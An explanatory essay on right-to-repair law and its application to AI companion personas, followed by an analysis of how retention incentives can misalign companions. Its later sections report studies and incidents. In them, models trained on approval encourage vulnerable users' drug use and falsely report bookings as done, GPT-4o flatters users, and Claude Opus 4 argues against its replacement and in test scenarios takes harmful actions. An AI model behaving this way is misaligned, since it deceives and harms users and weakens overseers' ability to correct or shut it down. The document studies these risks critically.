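Expensive repairs can also lead people to discard things worth keeping. Suppose a repair costs $100 to carry out and the repaired machine would be worth $200 to its owner. If the only repairer charges $250, the owner throws the machine away.

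Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman, whose models the OECD summarizes, show that cheap repairs can cause the opposite mistake, in which owners repair machines that would be more efficient to replace. If a replacement costs $200 to make but sells for $260, an owner will pay an independent shop $230 for a repair, although replacing the machine would have used $30 less in resources. A manufacturer that controls repairs can prevent this waste, and competition may lead it to pass the savings on to buyers. This argument works well for photocopiers but is much weaker for anything its owner loves, because the replacement may be worth very little to them.

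A company profits from exploiting locked-in customers when it gains more from them than it loses in new sales. Suppose 1,000 owners would each pay $100 more a year for service, and 100 new customers a year bring in a profit of $600 each. If the price increase drives away half the new customers, the company loses $30,000 but gains $105,000 from the owners and the remaining new customers. With 1,000 new customers a year, it would lose $300,000 and gain only $150,000. The incentive to exploit is therefore strongest when a company has many old customers and few new ones.

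The OECD adds that the product should be long-lasting, with parts or services specific to its brand. Buyers must also be unable to work out lifetime costs, and concern for its reputation must be too weak to restrain the company. In practice, competition authorities have usually also had to show weak competition in the market for the product itself, and successful cases are rare.

### What a sale gives up

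Lexmark sold some of its printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empties, got around a chip that prevented reuse, refilled the cartridges and resold them. Lexmark sued for patent infringement.

In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that a company that sells a patented item gives up all its patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions it tries to attach. Lexmark might still enforce its contract against the original customer, but it couldn't use its patents against a refiller that had never signed that contract. This principle, called patent exhaustion, lets the owner of a product use, repair and resell it.

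Two limits on exhaustion matter for software. It applies to sales, so a company that licenses a product instead of selling it keeps more control. It also covers only the item sold. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Court ruled that a farmer who bought patented seeds could not grow new generations of them without permission, because doing so copied them. Running a base model on another computer also requires copying it.

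### The case against Deere

A farmer who owns a tractor outright may still be unable to repair it without the manufacturer's software. Deere makes the only software that can carry out every electronic repair on its farm equipment. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states brought an antitrust case against Deere over its policy of giving the full version only to authorized dealers. The FTC alleged that this caused delays and raised farmers' costs. According to Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it couldn't monopolize repair services it didn't directly provide. But a manufacturer can profit from its dealers' repairs by selling parts to the dealers.

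Deere agreed to settle on July 8, 2026, without admitting the allegations. For ten years it must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, on "fair and reasonable terms". The remaining software functions are due by the end of 2026, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026). Deere must also share future repair tools once more than half its dealer locations have them.

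The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the parties filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, sets out seven factors that determine whether terms are fair, including what dealers pay and what farmers can afford. Deere can license its tools without giving up its intellectual property. For some machines, it also needs permission from an unnamed engine supplier, which it must make "reasonable best efforts" to get.

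The order has legal force only once a judge signs it, though Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. At the end of July, the FTC still listed the case as pending. Deere has also agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that the class has more than 200,000 members, so the average payment would be below $500 before legal fees. The judge has scheduled a final hearing for January 19, 2027.

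Campaigners had seen weaker deals before, which 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* says largely preserved the status quo. Golubock (2024), in *Fixing Right-to-Repair Law*, describes a similar disappointment with cars. After Massachusetts passed a repair law in 2012, carmakers agreed to follow its terms voluntarily, but the agreement had no force of law and did not bind companies that hadn't signed it.

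### How manufacturers change their prices

A right to repair may also affect the price of new products. *Right to Repair*, by Jin, Yang and Zhu, models a single manufacturer that sells a product lasting at most two periods. If the product fails after the first period, its owner can scrap it, pay the manufacturer to repair it or arrange an independent repair, which costs more than a repair costs the manufacturer. People differ in how much they value the product and can trade used units. The manufacturer sets the prices of new products and its own repairs, and a repair law lowers the cost of independent repair.

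Offering repairs can let a manufacturer charge more for a product, but each repaired product competes with the new ones it wants to sell. Suppose a product is worth $100 to a buyer in its first year and $60 in its second, and has a 25% chance of failing in between. The buyer would pay up to $145 for it without repairs and up to $160 with free repairs. If each repair costs the manufacturer $20, it would spend an average of $5 on repairs per product sold.

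Which effect is stronger depends on the cost of making a new unit.

| Cost of making a new unit | Before the law | As independent repair gets cheaper | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The manufacturer discourages repairs | It cuts the price of new units so that fewer people bother with repairs | They gain |
| Intermediate | It discourages repairs or allows only some | It first cuts the price, then raises it and repairs for free | They gain at first, then lose |
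| High | It already repairs for free | Nothing changes | None |

In the intermediate case, the manufacturer eventually finds it too expensive to keep discouraging repairs, so it raises the purchase price and includes free repairs. Buyers as a group can be worse off as a result. The environment can suffer too, because lower prices lead to more production, and older products may use more energy. When Jin and colleagues let the manufacturer choose durability as well, it sometimes responded to cheaper independent repairs by making the product less durable.

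These results come from a model with one seller, and Jin and colleagues leave competition to future work. In the main version, independent repair is only a threat, because the manufacturer sets prices so that nobody uses it. Jin and colleagues found similar patterns in numerical examples where people do repair their own products and can't resell them, which is closer to the situation of someone using an AI companion.

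### The case against repair laws

*Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right to Repair*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that repair laws raise prices, discourage innovation and undermine property rights. The think tank says manufacturers would pass on the cost of supplying parts and manuals, and might avoid useful designs that are hard to repair, such as phones sealed with glue to keep out water. In its view, the laws would also force companies to deal with repair shops they don't trust, reveal trade secrets and hand out tools for resetting security locks. It denies that manufacturers have a monopoly on repairs, pointing to more than 9,000 phone repair businesses.

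On prices, the think tank relies partly on Jin and colleagues, quoting their warning that a repair law can hurt manufacturers, consumers and the environment at once. But in their model, that happens only when production costs are intermediate and the cost of repair falls sharply. The model predicts that buyers of cheap products, which Jin and colleagues say include phones, gain. The number of phone repair shops is also weak evidence about tractors, for which only Deere makes the full software.

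The objections about security and trade secrets are stronger, but they concern what a company must hand over. Deere's settlement addresses some of them by requiring the company to license access to its tools without transferring ownership of the underlying technology.

### Robots and games that outlived their support

Sony sold about 150,000 of its original Aibo robot dogs between 1999 and 2006, and stopped repairing them in 2014. Many owners wanted to keep their own Aibo working rather than get another robot. A-Fun, a company founded by former Sony engineers, repaired hundreds of them. Nobody made the parts any longer, so A-Fun took parts from Aibos that other owners had donated. Before it did, a Buddhist temple held funerals for the donated robots. Owners paid for the repairs and often had to wait for parts.

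These repairs were possible because an old Aibo stored its software and what it had learned on a memory card in its body. Sony's new Aibo, launched in 2018, relies on a paid online service. Golubock notes that many devices now depend on software and data on remote servers, so fixing the device itself may not be enough.

Moxie, a children's robot that cost about $800, depended on its maker's servers to hold conversations. In December 2024 the maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, and that the robots would soon stop working. Parents wanted refunds or a way to keep their children's robots going. Embodied said it couldn't offer most of them refunds, but it released OpenMoxie, free software that lets a home computer replace the company's server. To use it, owners had to update the robot while the old servers were still running. They also needed some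 technical skill, and a paid OpenAI account for generating the conversation.

Embodied could offer this repair cheaply because another company could supply the language model, the most expensive component. Parents also took over from Embodied the responsibility for deciding what the robot could discuss with a child.

Video game players have asked for something similar. In March 2024 the publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers for *The Crew*, a 2014 racing game that needed them even when people played alone. A campaign called Stop Killing Games demanded that publishers leave the games they sell playable when support ends, but not that they run servers forever or give up their intellectual property. A European petition passed a million signatures in 2025, and Ubisoft added an offline mode to the game's sequel. Volunteers spent months building a replacement server for the original.

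The publishers' trade group, Video Games Europe, replied that many games can't work offline without an expensive redesign. It also warned that servers run by players would lack the publisher's protections against illegal content, and that companies might still be liable for that content. The cost objection is weaker for new games, because publishers can plan for the end of support while designing them.

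### What would count as repairing a persona

Repair laws typically cover parts, tools, manuals and electronic locks, each of which has a rough equivalent in a persona.

| | On a tractor | In a persona | Who could make use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | A replacement electronic component | Memory records, a character description, a voice or an earlier base model | The user for text; a provider for the voice and model |
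| Tool | Software that clears fault codes | A memory editor, an export function or a way to restore an earlier version | The user or the provider's support staff |
| Manual | Technical guides and known solutions | A record of changes, the hidden character instructions and a guide to the memory format | A new provider or a skilled volunteer |
| Lock | A check that rejects a new component until someone pairs it with the tractor | An unreadable file format, or a device that connects only to its maker's server | The provider, unless it shares the means to open it |

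If a companion's memory wrongly records that the user's sister has died, the user needs only a memory editor to correct it. If a new base model keeps bringing up the wrong memories, the provider may have to rebuild the search index. If the provider has closed, another company or a group of volunteers would have to reassemble the persona from whatever the user had saved.

It is less obvious what a repair should restore. The Deere order defines a working machine by its "factory specifications". A companion provider writes the specifications and can change them overnight, so an update that a user experiences as damage may be what the provider intended. For a persona, repair makes more sense as a return to an earlier state that the user chose, which requires a record of that state. Even then, some users may not accept the restored persona as the same companion.

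### Testing the analogy

Companion users mostly buy a service, which weakens their claim considerably. *Lexmark* protects people who bought an item, while a subscriber has bought only a period of access. But repair rights don't always require ownership. The Deere order treats a farmer who leases a tractor as its owner, and Golubock notes that the Copyright Act lets someone who leases a machine copy its software to repair it. By analogy, a subscriber could reasonably expect working memory and accurate records while paying. It is harder to argue that the provider owes them a working persona after they stop.

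The aftermarket argument is also harder to apply to subscriptions. Kodak sold machines and repairs separately, whereas a flat monthly fee covers both a persona and its upkeep, so there may be no separate repair market to monopolize. The analogy works better for companion robots that need a paid online service, and for voices or memory upgrades that users buy later. *Aftermarket Theory in Digital Markets* (Rosenthal, 2023) argues that courts could apply *Kodak* to digital platforms such as app stores. By the economic test, users would be most at risk on an app that has stopped growing, because it has many attached users and few potential new ones to deter.

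Another difference is that many people share one base model. A mechanic can fix one tractor without touching anyone else's, but a provider that restores an old model for one user has to keep the whole model available. If that costs $20,000 a month before anyone uses the model, the cost per user is $1 a month with 20,000 users and $100 with 200. Memories and character descriptions belong to individual users, so a provider can restore or export them one user at a time, and the shared model is not an objection to those repairs.

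Base models are also valuable trade secrets. A provider has good reason to withhold the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who had them could run a competing service. But someone who wants to talk to an old model needs only access to it, which the provider can give without sharing the weights. Similarly, Deere's settlement lets the company license its tools. Users would need a copy of the model only if the provider closed and nobody was left to give them access.

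A companion company that rents its base model may not be free to offer even that much. Like Deere with its engine supplier, it could promise only to ask for permission. If the model's developer refused or had retired the model, the company could still give users their companions' memories and character descriptions.

The most serious difference is that a repaired persona might lack its safety filters and could encourage a teenager's self-harm, whereas a badly repaired photocopier makes poor copies. Kodak made a weaker version of this argument when it claimed that it restricted parts to protect the quality of repairs. The Supreme Court doubted this because Kodak sold parts to customers who did their own repairs. Similarly, a provider that calls an old model too dangerous for its users should have to explain why it still sells the model to developers. A good answer might be that developers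 add their own safeguards and check users' ages.

A provider can restore a persona without removing its filters. The Deere order lets farmers restart a tractor that has shut down because of an emissions fault, but doesn't require Deere to do anything that breaks environmental law. The model repair law on which many state bills are based also covers the tools needed to turn security features back on after a repair. A provider could follow the same principle by restoring a companion's memory and manner under its current filters. This wouldn't satisfy users who object to the filters themselves, as Replika's users did when it removed erotic role-play. An adult may have a good case against such a restriction, but that case concerns what the product should allow, which repair law does little to address.

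### The claims that survive

Users have the strongest claim to the records of the relationship, including memories, chat logs and whatever they wrote about the character, in a format that other software can read. The provider can supply these without revealing its weights, keeping an old model running or removing a filter. It should also let users correct the records and tell them when it has changed the model or the persona's instructions. Hidden instructions are a harder case, because they may contain trade secrets or safety rules, but the provider could still describe the character they produce.

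People who buy a companion device should also be able to connect it to another server if its maker ends the service, as Moxie's owners could. This costs little if the maker plans for it, but a company in its last weeks may not have the money or staff to start the work.

A claim to continued access to an old base model is reasonable if enough users will pay the full cost and the provider has no good safety reason to refuse. Deere's settlement is a starting point for setting the price, since it takes into account both the company's costs and what customers can afford. But Deere's prices also have a benchmark in what dealers pay. Companion providers have no dealers, so the nearest equivalent may be what developers pay to use the same model.

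## What the incentives mean for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people would want and to keep them under human control. For a companion, this means the persona should act as its user would want after thinking over the relevant facts, and the people responsible for it should be able to change it, restrict it or switch it off.

What someone chooses in the moment can differ from their considered interest. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to a person who wants one now but also wants to quit. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found a possible case among chatbot users. Most participants picked a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees, over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not for the quality of its advice. Someone who picked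 it after a terrible day, for example, might still endorse that choice on reflection, so the preference alone doesn't prove that the chatbot is misaligned.

Correctability conflicts with attached users' wish for a companion to stay the same. Granting that wish would limit the provider's power to change the companion, and the provider needs that power to fix a dangerous persona.

### Misaligned firms and misaligned models

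A persona can work against its user because the company wants something the user wouldn't endorse, or because the model behaves in a way the company didn't intend. Seewa AI's "I miss you" emails worked as the developer intended, so any fault lies with the developer. GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, contrary to OpenAI's written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy.

Better training methods can help when a model departs from its company's aims, but not when the company aims for engagement at the user's expense. They may make that problem worse, because a model that follows the company's aims more closely would be more effective at keeping users engaged at their own expense.

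Many cases fall in between, because a company can reward something that predictably leads to flattery without wanting flattery. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which is about people who rely on chatbots for mental health support, argues for judging companies by their conduct and not by their intentions. On this view, a responsible company anticipates such tendencies, works to reduce them as it would any other safety problem, and puts the protection of vulnerable people before engagement. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, says in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

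### An argument in four premises

The argument that commercial incentives produce misaligned companions runs as follows:

1. A companion company's revenue depends on retaining users.
2. Signals of retention or approval therefore enter the model's training, or the choice between versions of it.
3. Optimizing for those signals produces flattery or manipulation in some users' conversations.
4. Users' attachment then makes the model harder to correct or withdraw.

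This can happen without anyone intending harm. If all four premises are true, the problem also reinforces itself, because attached users stay longer and so supply more of the revenue and signals.

### Whether revenue depends on retention

The lifetime value formula makes this premise almost true by definition for a subscription business. Retention also matters to companies that sell general assistants. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

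Return visits are a poor measure of how much good a companion does. OpenAI's defense is that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. This is often true, and a company that served its users perfectly would also have high retention. But in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots made people sadder to part with them without measurably improving their emotional health.

Retention also isn't the same as time spent. The pressure to lengthen conversations is greatest where a company sells advertising or in-app purchases.

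### How the signals reach the model

The most detailed public account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal of the work was to increase engagement.

In each round, paid annotators chose the more engaging reply from each pair they were shown, and Meta trained a reward model to predict their choices. It trained other models on real users' behavior to predict, for example, whether someone would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta then generated several replies to real users' messages, kept the highest-scoring ones and trained the next version on them. It followed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and is adjusted to favor those that score well.

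Meta tested new versions on live users for a week at a time. It measured "breadth", which reflects how regularly people used the characters at all, and "depth", which reflects how much those users engaged. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous one, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

One could object that user behavior played only a small part in the training. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward because Meta found the signals from live users too noisy. In the end, it used only two of those signals, predictions of whether a user would send another message and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. The training also clearly helped people who write characters, by reducing the share of replies that broke a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%.

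But the annotators also judged how engaging the replies were, and Meta judged each version mainly by its effect on engagement. So the premise holds here even if almost no raw user data reached the model. Nie and colleagues describe safety checks, and they tracked qualities such as preachiness, needless refusals and emoji use, but their list of main measures includes neither flattery nor users' well-being.

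Version 12 showed that a company can optimize too hard even for its own purposes. On users' messages, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and emoji use rose sharply. Meta then decided to keep that rate below 65%. Users' reactions evidently limit some kinds of excess, but Meta set the limit to protect engagement, and a persona can harm someone well before they lose interest.

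### Training on simulated approval

The third premise has the most experimental evidence, beginning with work on small models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from language models acting as users.

In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drug use, and rated replies highly if they encouraged it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. After a few rounds of training, the therapist encouraged drug use and the booking assistant reported bookings that had never gone through.

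Real therapy clients would often reward an honest reply, so the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated clients approve of harmful replies. These clients' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is the most worrying result for AI companions, because a persona with a long memory has many more clues about who is vulnerable.

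The attempted remedies only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting, the model trained this way tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather, instead of lying outright. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change in behavior, and when only 2% of clients were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

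Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to approve of harm, so the experiments show how training on such approval affects a model, but not how often real people give it. The experiments also rewarded approval within one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm, so the experiments provide no evidence that a model can learn to build up dependence over months.

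### The flattering update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public five months later, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

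Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, looked good, and users in a small live test liked the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were also more likely to come back daily. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. It began withdrawing the update within three days, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

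The episode is good evidence that approval signals can make a real product more sycophantic, though OpenAI changed several things at once and its explanation is partly a judgment. It also supports the objection that users dislike flattery and will punish it, which challenges the third premise. Complaints began right away, and when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) likewise reports that many ChatGPT users found flattery irritating and thought it made the chatbot less credible.

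This correction was incomplete. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Sam Altman said was also too sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Such reports can't establish what caused a crisis. But the people who complain about flattery may not be the people it harms, and a model that flatters only the users who welcome it may draw no complaints. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* also describes users who had come to depend on ChatGPT's validation and compared that dependence to an addiction.

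OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem and thought solving it fully would require substantial changes to how companies train models.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models, Qwen and Llama, competed for simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and twenty simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the simulated people's reasons for their choices.

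In the paper, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior.

The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of the time. The sales and election figures combine the gain from one training run with the harm from another. For the text-feedback method, the table shows the gain and harm from the same run.

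| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
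| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the relative increases look large because the problems were rare to begin with. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is a third of a percentage point, which is less than the variation between repeated measurements of the untrained model. Llama's social media disinformation fell. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by demographics instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

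The study therefore supports a weaker claim than its headline. Competing for approval often makes a model less honest, even when it is instructed to be truthful, but the effect varies a lot in size with the model and the audience. The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to humans, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. None of the tasks involved a continuing relationship. Someone who talks to the same persona every day has more chances to catch it in a lie and more reason to forgive it.

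### What companion conversations might reward

Evidence from emotionally intense conversations is less direct. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people, many of whom had exchanged very large numbers of messages with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it otherwise would have. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the conversation went on for over 50% longer.

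This is only a correlation, since people who are enjoying a conversation may both flirt more and stay longer. But a scoring model like Meta's learns from correlations. If it learned that claims of sentience come before long conversations, it could score those claims higher even if they don't make users stay longer. A scoring model that takes the whole conversation as input would attribute some of the effect to the user's earlier messages, so the risk is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

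However, Chai selected replies for engagement and still had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among five commercial apps. The third premise is therefore well supported as a general tendency and plausible for companions, but no study has yet trained a companion on retention and measured the effects on its most vulnerable users.

### The empathic shutdown problem

Alignment researchers have long asked whether an AI system would allow humans to turn it off. Knox and colleagues ask a related question, which they call the empathic shutdown problem: would "empathizing humans" agree to switch off a companion that they themselves consider dangerous, even if the companion doesn't resist? They compare the situation to families protecting a relative who has committed a crime. They add that many small refusals could together do substantial harm, for instance if millions of people defended companions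 that were only moderately addictive.

People hesitate to switch off machines that object. In a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, cited by Knox and colleagues, participants whose small humanoid robot fearfully objected to being turned off left it on more often than those whose robot did not object, and many gave compassion as a reason. In 2022, after Google's LaMDA chatbot had generated statements about fearing being turned off, Google engineer Blake Lemoine sought a lawyer for it, disclosed confidential information and lost his job.

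Companions often express needs of their own, which gives people many more occasions for such feelings. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed said her companion suddenly seemed "more like a person" than a tool. De Freitas argues that apps that earn money from engagement have an incentive to make users want to give care. If so, displays of need that keep users from leaving a conversation may also make them oppose the persona's later withdrawal.

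The definition requires people to think the machine is dangerous, and none of these people seems to have thought so. The fourth premise also faces a practical objection. A commercial companion runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can switch it off regardless of how its users feel. Users' empathy matters only if it changes what the provider does.

### Whether protest has changed a developer's decision

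User protest has delayed the withdrawal of a model at least once. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it to paying users within days, and kept it for another six months. When OpenAI announced the model's final retirement, it said feedback from these users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Some of the changes users resisted were safety improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back even though it had acknowledged the model's weakness in this area before removing it.

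The GPT-4o protests still aren't a clear case of the empathic shutdown problem. Most protesters probably didn't think GPT-4o was dangerous, and some wanted it for their work. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to listen to paying customers. A more realistic version of the problem may involve users who doubt there is any danger and a company that would lose money by overruling them.

Attentive users can also make a model easier to correct. User complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering update after its own tests had missed the fault. Attachment to a model probably makes correction harder when users like the fault. Users reported the crude flattery because it annoyed them, but they are more likely to defend a persona that gently agrees with everything they believe.

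The same may be true of safety filters. Knox and colleagues suggest that people who learn that their companion has artificial limits may feel pressure to free it from them. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, for example, users protested, and the company later restored it for earlier users.

### No natural end, or a sudden one

The empathic shutdown problem is part of a larger framework in which Knox and colleagues discuss eighteen potentially harmful traits of AI companions, four of them in detail. They trace each of the four back to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and forward to possible harms, such as reduced autonomy, and they present every causal link as a hypothesis for others to test. They chose traits that seemed plausibly harmful to them, drawing partly on science fiction, so a trait's inclusion isn't evidence that it does harm.

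One trait that Knox and colleagues examine in detail is the absence of a natural endpoint. Human relationships end through death, distance or conflict, but a companion could continue indefinitely, leaving the user to end the relationship alone. They quote a Replika user who realized that the companion's existence depended on their conversations. The user hadn't talked to it in the day or so since, and worried about what would happen to it if they ever had to stop for good.

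The other trait is vulnerability to "product sunsetting", or the end of service. The relationship ends because a company has failed or changed its plans, and the user has no say.

Knox and colleagues judge harm by comparison with a more responsible design, so an AI companion can be harmful both for lasting and for ending. A user may feel too guilty to leave, or may lose a companion they wanted to keep. Commercial incentives are a possible cause of both harms, since a company gains by keeping a paying customer forever and also by closing a product that no longer makes money.

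Whether a long-lived companion persona is good for users depends on how it affects them. One user might be a widower who chats with the persona for ten minutes each evening and has started seeing friends again, while another has stopped sleeping because the persona keeps confirming a delusion. Closing the service would hurt the widower and might help the other user, although a sudden loss could be dangerous for both. If the provider can correct the persona's tendency to confirm delusions, it doesn't have to choose between them, so long-lived personas are safest when they are easy to correct.

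Knox and colleagues suggest ways to design better endings to companion relationships. A companion could become less dependent on its user over time, or its story could reach a conclusion. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home. This was presumably easier on children than the death of a neglected pet. In case the company shuts down, the suggestions include insurance to keep servers running and contracts that oblige it to release its code. A company that charges by the month has little reason to let a companion's story end, and one that is about to fail may be unable to afford the shutdown protections. An ending that the company chooses for the user's own good could also override what the user wants on reflection, so users should probably have a say in it.

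### What developers promise about retired models

On November 4, 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but didn't commit to acting on them.

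Anthropic gave four reasons for retiring models more gently. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers can learn from old models. Models might also have morally relevant preferences or experiences, though Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, mostly by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left no other option. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make such behavior less likely.

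These commitments keep future access to old models possible without keeping the models available. Anthropic calls storing weights low-cost, but the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. Keeping ten old models available would cost about ten times as much as keeping one, even if hardly anyone used them.

Anthropic later made an exception for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but announced in February, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that all paying subscribers could continue to use it, partly because many users loved it. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for its essays. The company did not promise to do the same for other models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists several more retired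 since then, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on January 22, 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's original commitments as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but wanted practical ways to preserve access. OpenAI has promised ChatGPT users less. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, with fifteen days' notice, it said it would "always be clear about what's changing and when".

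Keeping a model's weights could make it easier to correct or withdraw the model, because the company could reverse the retirement. Users may object less to losing a companion for a few months while the provider fixes a fault than to losing it forever. But the prospect of its return could also keep users protesting. A promise to keep the weights also protects users only while the company survives, so it would do little to reassure customers of a smaller provider such as Character.AI.

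The interviews would carry their own risk if companion companies adopted them. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on context and other factors. A persona whose training rewarded emotional engagement might well produce a moving plea to be kept running, and publishing that plea would add to the pressure against withdrawing the persona.

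## Rules that would change the incentives

Anthropic's commitments on retired models are voluntary and bind no other company. Lawmakers could go further by restricting how companies retain users, making it easier for users to leave, or making it more expensive to change or close a persona that people rely on. So far, nearly all law specific to AI companions concerns engagement, mostly through warnings and protections for minors.

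### Companion laws in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires operators of AI companions to tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Operators must also publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis line. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and advice, and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

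The law doesn't limit how a companion keeps an adult talking. A California Assembly floor analysis (2025) described the bill as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the provision closest to that aim was removed. According to an earlier Assembly committee analysis, operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. This requirement might have covered Linky's random card draws. Operators would also have needed regular outside audits.

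A company can comply with the rest without losing much engagement. The three-hour reminder applies to continuing conversations, so someone who chats in several shorter sittings may never see it. Because the duties to minors depend on what the operator knows, a company has a reason not to find out how old its users are.

It is also unclear which general assistants the law covers. It exempts a chatbot used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. That exemption would be hard to claim for ChatGPT, since some people treat it as a friend. But a covered chatbot must also be able to sustain a relationship, and in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty about what counts as sustained.

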